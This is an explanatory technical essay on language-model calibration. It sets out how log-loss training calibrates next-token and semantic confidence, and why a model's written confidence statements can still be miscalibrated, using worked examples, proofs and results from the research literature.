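# Why calibrated next-token probabilities need not yield calibrated verbalized confidence

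## Calibration and the ways to read a language model's confidence

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given some words, it computes how likely each possible continuation is, and by adding one continuation after another it can produce an essay, a piece of software or an answer to a question. Some answers are wrong but usually read as fluently as right ones, so people who rely on them would like to know how likely each one is to be correct. They can get an estimate from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, or they can ask the model how sure it is. The two estimates often disagree, and in some models the internal probabilities closely match how often the answers are correct, while written statements such as "I'm 90% sure" do not.

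### Tokens, log loss, base and tuned models

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Portugal" might be one token and "Shylock" two, "Shy" and "lock", depending on the model's vocabulary. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. To generate text, the software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw, and a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged.

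Training uses a very large body of text. At each position, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and the training procedure assigns a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is called the log loss, cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty. On average, the penalty is lowest when the probabilities equal the true frequencies, which is why people expect this training to produce calibration.

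A model with only this training is a base model, which continues documents. Given a trivia question, it may answer, or it may produce ten more trivia questions, since quiz pages look like that. Developers usually train it further on example conversations, the preferences of human raters, or rewards for answers that pass an automatic check. This produces a tuned model, such as the chatbots people talk to. Much of this later training has a goal other than predicting existing text, so it may not preserve any calibration that log loss gave the probabilities.

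### What it means for confidence to be calibrated

The definition that work on language models generally uses comes from research on image and document classifiers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each at confidence 0.8: about 80 of them should be right. In general, confidence is perfectly calibrated if

Pr(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

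The left-hand side is a frequency over a set of questions, so calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of questions. A model that is calibrated on trivia can be badly miscalibrated on arithmetic. The formula does not apply to a single answer, which is either right or wrong.

Next-token calibration is the same property applied to the event that a particular token comes next. When a model gives a token a probability of 0.3, that token should come next 30% of the time. "Correct" here means only that the token came next in the text.

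No finite test can check the formula at every value of p. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare, within each bin, the average confidence with the share of right answers. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

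If a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, and 50 more at 60% and gets 30 right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0, and the ECE is 0.05. Papers calculate ECE differently. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale into bins of equal width. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with an equal number of predictions in each and, for multiple-choice questions, counts only the model's top choice. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) counts the confidence in all four options, three of which are always wrong. Readers may therefore learn little about which model is better calibrated by comparing an ECE of 0.10 in one paper with 0.15 in another.

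The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01 and a wrong answer at 90% costs 0.81. Constant confidence of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. For answers that are right with probability p, a stated confidence of c has an expected score of

p(1 − p) + (c − p)².

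*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo et al., 2026) uses this split in its proofs. The second term is zero only when c equals p, so the honest probability is always the best one to state. The first term is the uncertainty that remains even then, so a perfectly calibrated model can still have a Brier score well above zero.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how confidence ranks the answers, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged.

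Three imaginary models show how these measures come apart. Each answers 100 questions and gets 60 right.

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 99% on every right answer, 90% on every wrong one | 0.37 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 80% on 50 answers (40 right), 40% on the other 50 (20 right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

A model that always gives 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. Wang and colleagues and *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) both make this point about constant confidence. A model that gives 99% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong is badly overconfident about its errors, yet its numbers separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A user with some graded answers could learn to relabel 99%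 as 100% and 90% as 0%, which would correct the overconfidence. Relabelling can't make the constant 60% more informative, because every answer has the same number. So a poor ECE with a good AUROC is often a fixable problem of scale, while a good ECE with an AUROC near 0.5 may be of very little use.

### One trivia question, four readings

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) use the question "In a Shakespeare play, Launcelot Gobbo is whose servant?" as an example in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*. The expected answer is Shylock, the moneylender in *The Merchant of Venice*, though Launcelot leaves him during the play to serve Bassanio. Suppose a model answers "Shylock". We can measure its confidence in at least four ways, illustrated below with invented numbers.

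**Answer probability** is the probability that the model gives to the tokens of the answer. If "Shy" has probability 0.50 as the first token, and "lock" has probability 0.98 after "Shy", the answer probability of "Shylock" is 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49. This understates the model's confidence in the answer, because some of the remaining probability is on "The moneylender Shylock" and "He serves Shylock", which mean the same thing. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*: different strings for one concept, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for a fixed amount of probability. Longer answers also tend to score lower, since each additional token multiplies the probability by a number that is at most 1, and some researchers correct for length. Answer probability therefore measures confidence in a particular string. Adding up the probabilities of all the paraphrases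 would help, but Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) note in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that the paraphrases of a complex claim are too numerous and too hard to delimit to sum over.

Multiple-choice questions mostly avoid the problem that a language model assigns probabilities to text rather than to answers. Kadavath and colleagues list the options in the prompt under the labels (A), (B) and so on, and read the probability of each label. One token then stands for the whole answer, so its probability can be used as the probability of that answer.

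Reading an answer's probability directly requires the model's token probabilities, which services usually supply as logarithms, or log-probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one with downloadable parameters, can compute them. Access has shrunk for commercial models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. According to the same paper, Google's Gemini stopped providing them with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude never offered them. Seven of the nine models studied in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) did not expose log-probabilities.

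**P(True)** comes from Kadavath and colleagues. They show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and read the probability that the model puts on (A). In a variant, the prompt also lists five answers sampled from the model as "brainstormed ideas" for comparison. Suppose the result for "Shylock" is 0.81. This is confidence in the judgement that the proposed answer is true, so it does not depend on how many other ways there are to phrase that answer. P(True) also works for questions with several right answers. "Shylock" and "Bassanio" could both have a P(True) of 0.8, whereas their answer probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

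P(True) is a next-token probability in a specially built context. Although the procedure asks the model a question, the number comes from the token probabilities rather than the written reply. The most likely reply is "(A)" whether P(True) is 0.55 or 0.95, so only someone who can see the probabilities can tell the two cases apart. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues accordingly class it as a logit-based method (logits are the raw scores behind the token probabilities), and Lin and colleagues call their version the "indirect logit". P(True) requires the same access as answer probability, or a substitute for it, so Tian and colleagues, working with closed models, asked repeatedly and counted how often the model answered "True".

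**Semantic confidence** is the share of sampled answers that carry the most common meaning. Suppose a model is asked the same question ten times at temperature 1 and answers "Shylock" four times, "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" twice, "He serves Shylock" once, "Bassanio" twice and "Jessica" once. Seven of the ten answers mean Shylock, so the semantic confidence is 0.7. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group two answers together if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller purpose-built one. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use a strong second model to reduce each reply to a short standard answer. The grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, their method treated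 "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings and registered uncertainty where there was hardly any.

Semantic confidence is the share of a model's replies that would mean the same thing as a given answer. If all ten sampled replies were "Jessica", it would be 1.0. Measuring it requires only the text of the replies, not the probabilities, but it takes many runs per question, and ten samples can only resolve tenths. Tian and colleagues use "label probability" for the frequency of the most common answer among ten samples, after a language model has merged equivalent answers. That is semantic confidence as defined here, not answer probability.

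**Verbalized confidence** is whatever the model writes about its own certainty, such as "90%" or "fairly sure". It can be read from one ordinary reply, so the method works on any model that produces text. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected it from 15 leading models by prompting alone. Tian and colleagues vary the request, asking the model for an answer and a probability together, for the answer first and the probability in a second round, or for several guesses with a probability for each.

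Researchers must convert a phrase such as "likely" to a number before they can score it. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions, one based on a survey of 123 people and the other on how often the model was right when it used the phrase. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues space seven phrases evenly from "very low" at 0 to "very high" at 1. But it may be a mistake to assign each phrase a single number. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages for a lower and an upper bound on each expression, and Japanese speakers gave high-certainty expressions lower values than speakers of the other six languages did. Some of the calibration error in a phrase may therefore come from the conversion rather than the model.

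A reader takes a verbalized confidence to be about a claim. Lin and colleagues compare it to a person saying that a vaccine will likely be effective, where the confidence concerns the vaccine and not the string "vaccine". In the same way, "Shylock, 90% sure" is about who Launcelot's master is. This makes verbalized confidence the closest of the four readings to what a user wants to know. It is also the only one that an ordinary user normally sees.

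The written number, however, has its own probability. Suppose that after "Shylock. My confidence is" the model gives the token "90" a probability of 0.7. This is a next-token probability, like the 0.50 for "Shy", and next-token calibration requires only that "90" follow in 70% of such cases. The written "90%" is a statement about Shakespeare, and it is calibrated only if nine in ten of the answers given with it are right. Training could therefore make the token probabilities calibrated and still leave the model writing "90%" beside answers that are right far less often.

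## What log loss calibrates: the distribution over text

A model's average log loss is lowest when the probability it gives each possible next token equals how often that token follows the same preceding words in the training distribution. These frequencies describe text, not the world. Among all the documents that begin with the same words, in the training mixture of web pages, books and code, some share continue with "Paris" and another share with "Rome", and the model's probabilities have to match those shares.

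### The lowest possible loss

Write p(t) for the share of documents in which token t comes next, and q(t) for the probability the model gives it. The expected log loss is the average of −log q(t) over tokens that occur with frequency p(t). It splits into two parts:

−Σ p(t) log q(t) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives the same identity for whole sequences of tokens. The first part, H(p) = −Σ p(t) log p(t), is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is. No model can reduce it. The second part, D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the text. It is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies exactly.

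Suppose "Paris" follows a given context in 60% of cases and "Rome" in 40%. A model that gives these probabilities has an expected log loss of 0.673, which is the entropy of the distribution. If the model gives 70% and 30% instead, the loss rises to 0.696, and at 99% and 1% it rises to 1.85. Statisticians call a loss proper if stating the true probabilities minimizes its expected value, and strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well. Log loss and the Brier score are both strictly proper.

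The result extends from single tokens to whole texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the token losses add up to the negative logarithm of the text's probability. A model with the lowest possible loss would therefore reproduce the distribution over whole texts. It would be calibrated about anything that can be determined from the text alone, such as how often answers to a trivia question name Shylock. It would also reproduce mistakes, so if 30% of the documents that answer a question give the same wrong date, the model would give that date a probability of 30%.

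### Calibration without the lowest loss

No real model reaches this minimum, so the derivation does not yet explain why real models are calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers search only a limited family of models, and the one with the lowest loss can be badly calibrated.

Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability that a point belongs to the second of two classes. The classes have equal numbers of points, with the first spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the second from −1 to 3. They overlap from −1 to 1, where the correct probability is 0.5. An S-curve can't stay flat there and then jump to 1, so it climbs through the overlap and reaches about 0.8 at the right-hand edge. Logistic regression can also fit a constant 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated,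 but the miscalibrated curve has lower log loss because it does much better on the points outside the overlap.

Calibration follows from a weaker condition than the lowest possible loss. Suppose a model gives 70% to each event in a set, and 60% of them happen. Replacing 70% with 60% wherever it appears would lower the expected log loss on those cases from 0.696 to 0.673. If 70% of the events had happened, no other single number would have given a lower loss. More generally, Błasiok and colleagues prove that a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment that depends only on its own output would lower its expected loss. This holds for every strictly proper loss, however far the predictor is from the truth. *V-ECE* (2026) uses this result to estimate calibration error as the amount by which the best such adjustment would lower the loss.

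Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reach a similar conclusion with a single adjustment. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability, multiply those probabilities by a factor s, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1 again. Let q(A) be the total probability the model gives to these texts and p(A) the share of real text that they make up. At s = 1, the slope of the expected log loss is

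q(A) − p(A).

Unless the two are equal, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss. So they should be close once training reaches a local minimum, provided the model can represent the rescaling. This property covers only one threshold and is weaker than a low ECE. Kalai and colleagues also note that a model that assigns equal probability to all possible texts satisfies it perfectly, even though such a model contains no information about language.

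The argument that training finds such adjustments is informal. A simple adjustment of the output takes only a few extra layers in a neural network, so Błasiok and colleagues reason that a large network should be close to calibrated if it has been trained until no simple adjustment would lower its loss. This must hold on new data, not just on the training data. The overconfident image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied fit their small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Many language models, by contrast, are trained on each text only once. Nakkiran and colleagues add that language-model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it rises, whereas classifier developers often continue because the share of correct labels is still improving.

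### From strings to answers

The argument so far covers the probabilities of tokens and strings, but users care about answers. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to answers in a paper that first appeared in November 2025 and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026.

They start with a function B that takes a question and the text of a reply and assigns the reply to a group. B can sort replies in any way, even by the confidence phrase they contain, but the main case is grouping by meaning. A group's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the strings in it. The table gives invented numbers for "What is the capital of France?"

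| Reply | Group | Probability | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | 0.40 | 0.343 |
| "It's Paris" | Paris | 0.20 | 0.171 |
| "The capital is Paris" | Paris | 0.10 | 0.086 |
| "Rome" | Rome | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| "It's Rome" | Rome | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| "Berlin" | Berlin | 0.05 | 0.067 |

The Paris group has a probability of 0.40 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.70, which is the semantic confidence that sampling estimates. The model is B-confidence-calibrated if the top group contains the reference answer on 70% of the questions where that group has a probability of 0.70, and likewise for every other value.

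Suppose that on such questions the top group is right only 60% of the time. The correction in the last column multiplies the probability of every string in the top group by 0.643 and rescales, which lowers the group's total probability to 0.60 and leaves the proportions within it unchanged. The log loss rises by log(0.7/0.6) = 0.154 when the top group is right and falls by log(0.4/0.3) = 0.288 when it is wrong. With 60% right and 40% wrong, the average loss falls by 0.023, the same reduction as in the token example. The correction makes the model worse on the France question, since Paris is the right answer, but better on average over all the 70% questions.

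The main theorem states that for any model, any B and any distribution of questions, the model is perfectly B-confidence-calibrated if and only if no correction of this kind lowers its expected log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues call this second condition local loss optimality. The correction can raise or lower the probabilities of all strings in the top group by a common factor, up to about 2.7 in either direction, and that factor may depend only on the group's probability.

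The proof applies a correction gradually and takes the slope of the loss at the start. That slope is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each confidence level weighted by how strongly the correction acts there. If the slope is zero for every correction, the gap must be zero at every confidence level. The converse holds because log loss is convex in the logarithms of the probabilities, so where the slope is zero, a bigger correction doesn't reduce the loss either. In an approximate version for imperfect models, an average gap of 0.1 between confidence and accuracy implies that some correction would reduce log loss by at least 0.02 per answer, close to the 0.023 in the example.

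The theorem concerns only the top group. Full calibration requires the probabilities of all the groups to be right at once. Achieving it would take a much larger set of corrections, and Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect training to find them all.

### What the model must predict about its own answer

A language model can't adjust the Paris group directly, because it produces one token at a time. To make every Paris reply less likely, it has to change the probabilities of "Paris", "It's" and "The" as first tokens, each by the right amount. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the amount. If k is the factor for the group, here 0.643, each next-token probability changes in proportion to

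1 + (k − 1) × g,

where g is the probability that the reply will end up in the top group if that token comes next. For "Paris", g is 1 and the factor is 0.643. For "Rome", g is 0 and the factor is 1. "It's" begins replies with a total probability of 0.25, of which 0.20 ends in Paris, so g is 0.8 and the factor is 0.714. Rescaling then makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To apply this formula, the model needs the probability of the top group before it writes the first token, since k depends on it, and then the value of g at each step. Both are predictions about what the model itself will write, so neither requires the correct answer to the question. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated when, given only the question, it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers. This should be easy for "What is the capital of France?"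 but may be impossible for a maths problem that takes ten steps of working.

Only part of this chain has a proof:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated exactly when no correction of its top group lowers the loss | Proved |
| Training removes every correction that the model could easily learn | Assumed, with a proof for an idealized case |
| The corrections are easy to learn if the model can predict its own answers | Proved that they are then easy to compute, but not that training would learn them |

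*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) analyzes the idealized case, in which the network has the lowest loss of any network its size. It shows that if a network has a calibration gap of size β, some fix would lower its squared loss by at least β². If slightly larger networks can include that fix but their loss is barely lower, the gap must be small. In practice, gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find the best network of a given size, so this result supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

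The theory also assumes that the test questions resemble the training text. No developer trains a base model only on trivia, but Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on a large and varied body of text should have much the same effect as training on trivia alone, provided the model can identify the type of question. They expect an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The answer that people often write may be incorrect according to the answer key, so a model can match the text well and still be miscalibrated on the test.

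### Tests on short answers, chains of thought and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture in over 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mainly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers chose because they were hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt began with five worked examples in one of three styles: a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The team used chains of thought only for mathematics.

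For each question, they drew 50 replies at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning, extracting short mathematical answers by pattern matching. They counted the model's answer as correct if the largest group matched the reference answer. They measured calibration with a smoothed form of ECE.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Calibration was also similar for phrase and sentence answers, even though the sentence prompts encouraged varied wording. This is good evidence that the calibration extends beyond particular strings, because spreading an answer over many phrasings should have disrupted calibration that held only for strings.

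On OpenMathInstruct-2, the Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters had calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.031 for short and one-sentence answers, but between 0.20 and 0.23 with chains of thought. The base models were underconfident when they used chains of thought. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up a modest share of the 50 replies. A model that gives the right answer in 30 replies and scatters the other 20 over different numbers has a semantic confidence of 0.6, which is far too low if its top answer is right on nearly every such question.

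Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by their condition, because the model can't tell where its reasoning will end up before it has written it. The length of the text may also contribute. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of model-generated text with the models' log loss on human text. The two should be equal at every position for a calibrated model. They gave models 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a program and let them continue for up to 1,024 tokens. The log loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the generated text kept rising above it.

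Log loss trains a model on contexts that people wrote, but during generation the context fills up with the model's own tokens. An odd token makes the next one harder to predict, and small errors accumulate. Larger models were hardly better at avoiding this on articles and stories, and moderately better on code. So good next-token calibration on human text doesn't ensure the right amount of randomness in a long reply. Errors have little room to build up in a short trivia answer but much more in a long chain of thought, where extra randomness would scatter the final answers, a pattern Nakkiran and colleagues observed in base models.

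Many tuned models were miscalibrated in all three styles, usually through overconfidence. The theory makes no prediction for models whose last stage of training did not use a proper loss, so this result does not contradict it. One comparison used three related models. The first, Mistral-7B-v0.1, is a base model. The second adds supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example replies and still uses log loss. The third adds direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to favour the one raters preferred and does not use a proper loss. With one-sentence answers, the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the base and supervised models were better calibrated.

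This fits the view that the training objective matters more than tuning itself. But the comparison covers only one family of models, and the preference stage also used different data, so it can't isolate the effect of the objective. The first version of the paper attributed the loss of calibration to reinforcement learning, while the abstract of the ICLR version by Nakkiran and colleagues refers more broadly to "instruction-tuning procedures". Other aspects of tuning may also contribute.

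### Testing the condition itself

According to the conjecture, calibration depends on whether a model can predict its own answers, and one can test that ability without knowing which answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues did so with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model without changing its original parameters. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and sampled 50 replies to each GSM8K question. They then trained an add-on to produce the extracted answers directly from the question. For chains of thought, the add-on had to give the answers the reasoning would have led to, without doing the reasoning.

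On 2,000 held-out questions, they again used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the add-on's log loss minus the entropy of the answers, to measure how far the add-on's predictions were from the model's real distribution of answers. Five sizes and three styles gave 15 points. The original model was well calibrated where the divergence was small and poorly calibrated where it was large.

Most of the poorly calibrated cases were chains of thought, which differ from short answers in many ways besides predictability. The 0.5-billion-parameter model with one-sentence answers is stronger evidence because it used no chain of thought, yet its answers were hard to predict and its calibration was poor, as the conjecture implies. Still, 15 points from one family of models on one dataset are modest support for a general mechanism.

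Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tested tuned models, including some trained to reason at length, on seven datasets of science and mathematics questions. Replies averaged 286 tokens on the easiest dataset and 2,403 on the hardest. Agreement among ten sampled replies was well calibrated across model families, even though earlier results from Nakkiran and colleagues implied that both tuning and long reasoning could harm its calibration.

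The two studies measured somewhat different things. For multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked about each option separately, so they measured agreement on a yes-or-no judgement rather than on an open-ended answer. They summarized calibration by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high even if confidence is always too high. But their calibration plots also showed good alignment. They left base models out of this part because those models did not handle the long-form task well enough. The findings don't contradict the theory, which leaves open what happens after tuning, but they count against a general rule that tuning or reasoning destroys semantic calibration. Müller and colleagues warn that agreement fails as a guide when a model repeats the same mistake in every reply.

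Nakkiran and colleagues limit their claim to this sampling-based confidence. They think some kinds of training might also calibrate verbalized confidence, but they do not test this or claim that their mechanism would produce it.

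## Why the guarantee stops short of confidence statements

When a model states its confidence, the number it writes after "Confidence:" is a token like any other, so log loss compares the model's probabilities with the numbers that people wrote in that position. If people write "90%" too often, a model that matches them will do so too. The argument has five steps, each with a different kind of support:

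1. After a question, an answer and the word "Confidence:", the expected log loss is lowest when the model gives each number a probability equal to the share of authors who write it in that context. (Proved, because log loss is strictly proper.)
2. Authors choose the number according to what they believe, how they want to come across and which numbers people usually write. Whether the answer is right matters only as far as it affects these things. (An observation about people.)
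3. A model can therefore have the lowest possible loss on confidence statements while its stated numbers differ from how often its answers are right. (An inference from the theory.)
4. The numbers would agree with the model's accuracy if the authors were calibrated and the model's answers were right as often as theirs at each stated number. Log loss ensures neither. (Also an inference.)
5. So calibrated next-token probabilities do not imply calibrated verbalized confidence, though they do not rule it out.

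The theorem by Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't establish that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Applied to replies grouped by the confidence phrase they contain, it would show only that the most likely phrase appears in the text as often as the model predicts.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild, 2026) argues that a model learns from text how people talk about their confidence, but not how accurate those people are. It is a position paper by people affiliated with a company, and it recommends a different kind of model for quantitative work. Its claim that the failure lies where "training cannot reach" is too strong, because Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to write reasonably calibrated confidence levels. The argument shows that prediction alone does not guarantee calibrated statements,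 but it leaves open what other training can do.

Log loss also doesn't depend on the numerical values that tokens represent. *ConfTuner* (2025), which presents a method for training models to state their confidence, points out that a scoring rule for probabilities needs a number to score, whereas a language model produces a sequence of tokens such as "Confidence: 80%". If the next token in the training text is "80" and the model gives it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is the same whether the remaining 0.5 went to "79" or to "10". A Brier score on the stated numbers would be very different in the two cases.

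### A mixture of authors

Training text comes from many kinds of writer, and the probability of a confidence statement is an average over them. For a question q, an answer a and a confidence statement c,

p(c | q, a) = Σ p(author | q, a) × p(c | author, q, a),

where the sum runs over kinds of author. The first factor is how likely it is that this kind of author wrote the text so far. The second is how often such an author, having given this answer, goes on to write c.

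Suppose forum posters write "90%" after 80% of their answers to a certain kind of question, while practised forecasters do so after 20%. On a page that has a 75% chance of being a forum post and a 25% chance of being a forecaster's log, the probability of "90%" is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. If the page's layout makes a forecaster's log 90% likely, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. It falls only because the likely author has changed, since the question, the answer and what the model has learned about the subject are the same in both cases.

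This formula is an identity of probability theory, so it holds for any text, whatever happens inside the network. A stronger view is that a base model works as a simulator, inferring from the context what kind of person is writing and continuing as that person would. The same model can then write as a physicist on one page and a conspiracy theorist on the next. On this view, the model is distinct from the people it simulates.

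Andreas (2022) tested a small version of this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*. The training text was an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its writers believed one set of propositions, a third believed a different set, and the rest believed everything in both sets, including contradictions. Each article had a single writer and listed ten propositions that writer believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels.

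Of the articles it then generated, 31% were consistent with the first kind of author, 33% with the second and 36% only with the third. After five tokens, a simple linear classifier could identify the kind of author from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of the generated propositions matched that author's beliefs.

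Andreas concludes that a model trained on people who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the individual authors it models in a given context have them. If that is right, a base model's "90%" expresses a simulated author's confidence, and the model itself may have no single state of confidence.

This problem is worse when the answer is false. Andreas imagines a model that happens to generate the words "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To continue plausibly, it must predict what someone who believes this would write next, although the belief is false and rare. Similarly, once a model has written a wrong answer, the most plausible continuation is what someone who gave that answer would write, and such people mostly believe their answers. Their confidence may be high, and even higher than average if the mistake is typical of very confident people. A model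 could therefore use accurate information that the answer is false to predict a more confident author. This extension to confidence statements is an inference from the mixture formula.

There is evidence that context also affects which kind of author a large model imitates. Andreas reviews an experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. With a standard prompt, about 38% of the answers were truthful. When the prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had deliberated carefully, the share rose to 58%, which still left 42% untruthful. A prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered the share to under 20%. None of the prompts contained facts about the test questions. The experiment did not measure stated confidence.

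The simulator view is an idealization. Andreas notes that real models infer authors much less cleanly than the toy network does, and sometimes contradict themselves within a paragraph. The view also allows a model to answer more accurately than the people it imitates. The author of a quiz page can copy the answers from a reference book, but a model that predicts the page has to produce them itself. Even if the model becomes better at this than most authors, its loss after "Confidence:" could still be lowest when it predicts what those authors would write.

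### A worked example with 100 authors

Suppose the training text includes many pages on which people answer a quiz question and then state their confidence. Take 100 typical authors, each with a different question, who only ever write "90%" or "60%". These numbers are invented:

| | Wrote "90%" | Wrote "60%" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 51 | 9 | 60 |
| Answer wrong | 30 | 10 | 40 |
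| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

A perfect text predictor, sampled at temperature 1, reproduces all these rates. Its answers are right 60% of the time. It gives "90%" a probability of 51/60 = 0.85 after a right answer and 30/40 = 0.75 after a wrong one. These probabilities exactly match the frequencies in the text, so next-token calibration is perfect.

As statements about the answers, the numbers are poor. Answers marked "90%" are right in 51 of 81 cases, or 63%, and answers marked "60%" in 9 of 19 cases, or 47%. The calibration error is

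0.81 × |0.630 − 0.9| + 0.19 × |0.474 − 0.6| = 0.243.

The AUROC is 0.55, barely above chance. The Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.24 the model would get if it wrote "60%" every time.

These results hold even if the model can identify every wrong answer. After a wrong answer, it still gives "90%" a probability of 0.75, because three quarters of the authors who were wrong wrote "90%". The model's confidence statements therefore reflect how well the authors could tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how well the model can.

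A model that couldn't recognize its wrong answers would give "90%" a probability of 0.81 whether its answer was right or wrong. Its AUROC would be only 0.50, but its calibration error would still be 0.243, because both models state 84.3% on average and are right 60% of the time. In this example, better self-knowledge would not improve calibration.

Training gives the model some incentive to recognize wrong answers. A model that can recognize them lowers its expected log loss on the confidence number from 0.486 to 0.479, a reduction of about 0.008 before rounding. If authors always wrote "90%" when they were right and "60%" when they were wrong, the reduction would be 0.673. The strength of the incentive therefore depends on how closely the confidence authors write is tied to whether they are right.

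Log loss can also penalize a more accurate confidence number. Suppose a model detects that an answer is wrong and gives "60%" a probability of 0.99. Its expected loss on that token would be 3.46, compared with 0.56 for the model that matches the authors. So if a base model somehow began to report its uncertainty more faithfully than the authors report theirs, further training on the same text would push it back toward their pattern.

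The token probabilities can contain information that the written number loses. If we weight each possible confidence number by its probability, a model that recognizes wrong answers has an average stated confidence of 85.5% after a right answer and 82.5% after a wrong one. The gap is only three points, but someone who saw the probabilities could separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Software that always picks the most likely token would print "90%" in both cases.

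### Sampling stories and writing a percentage

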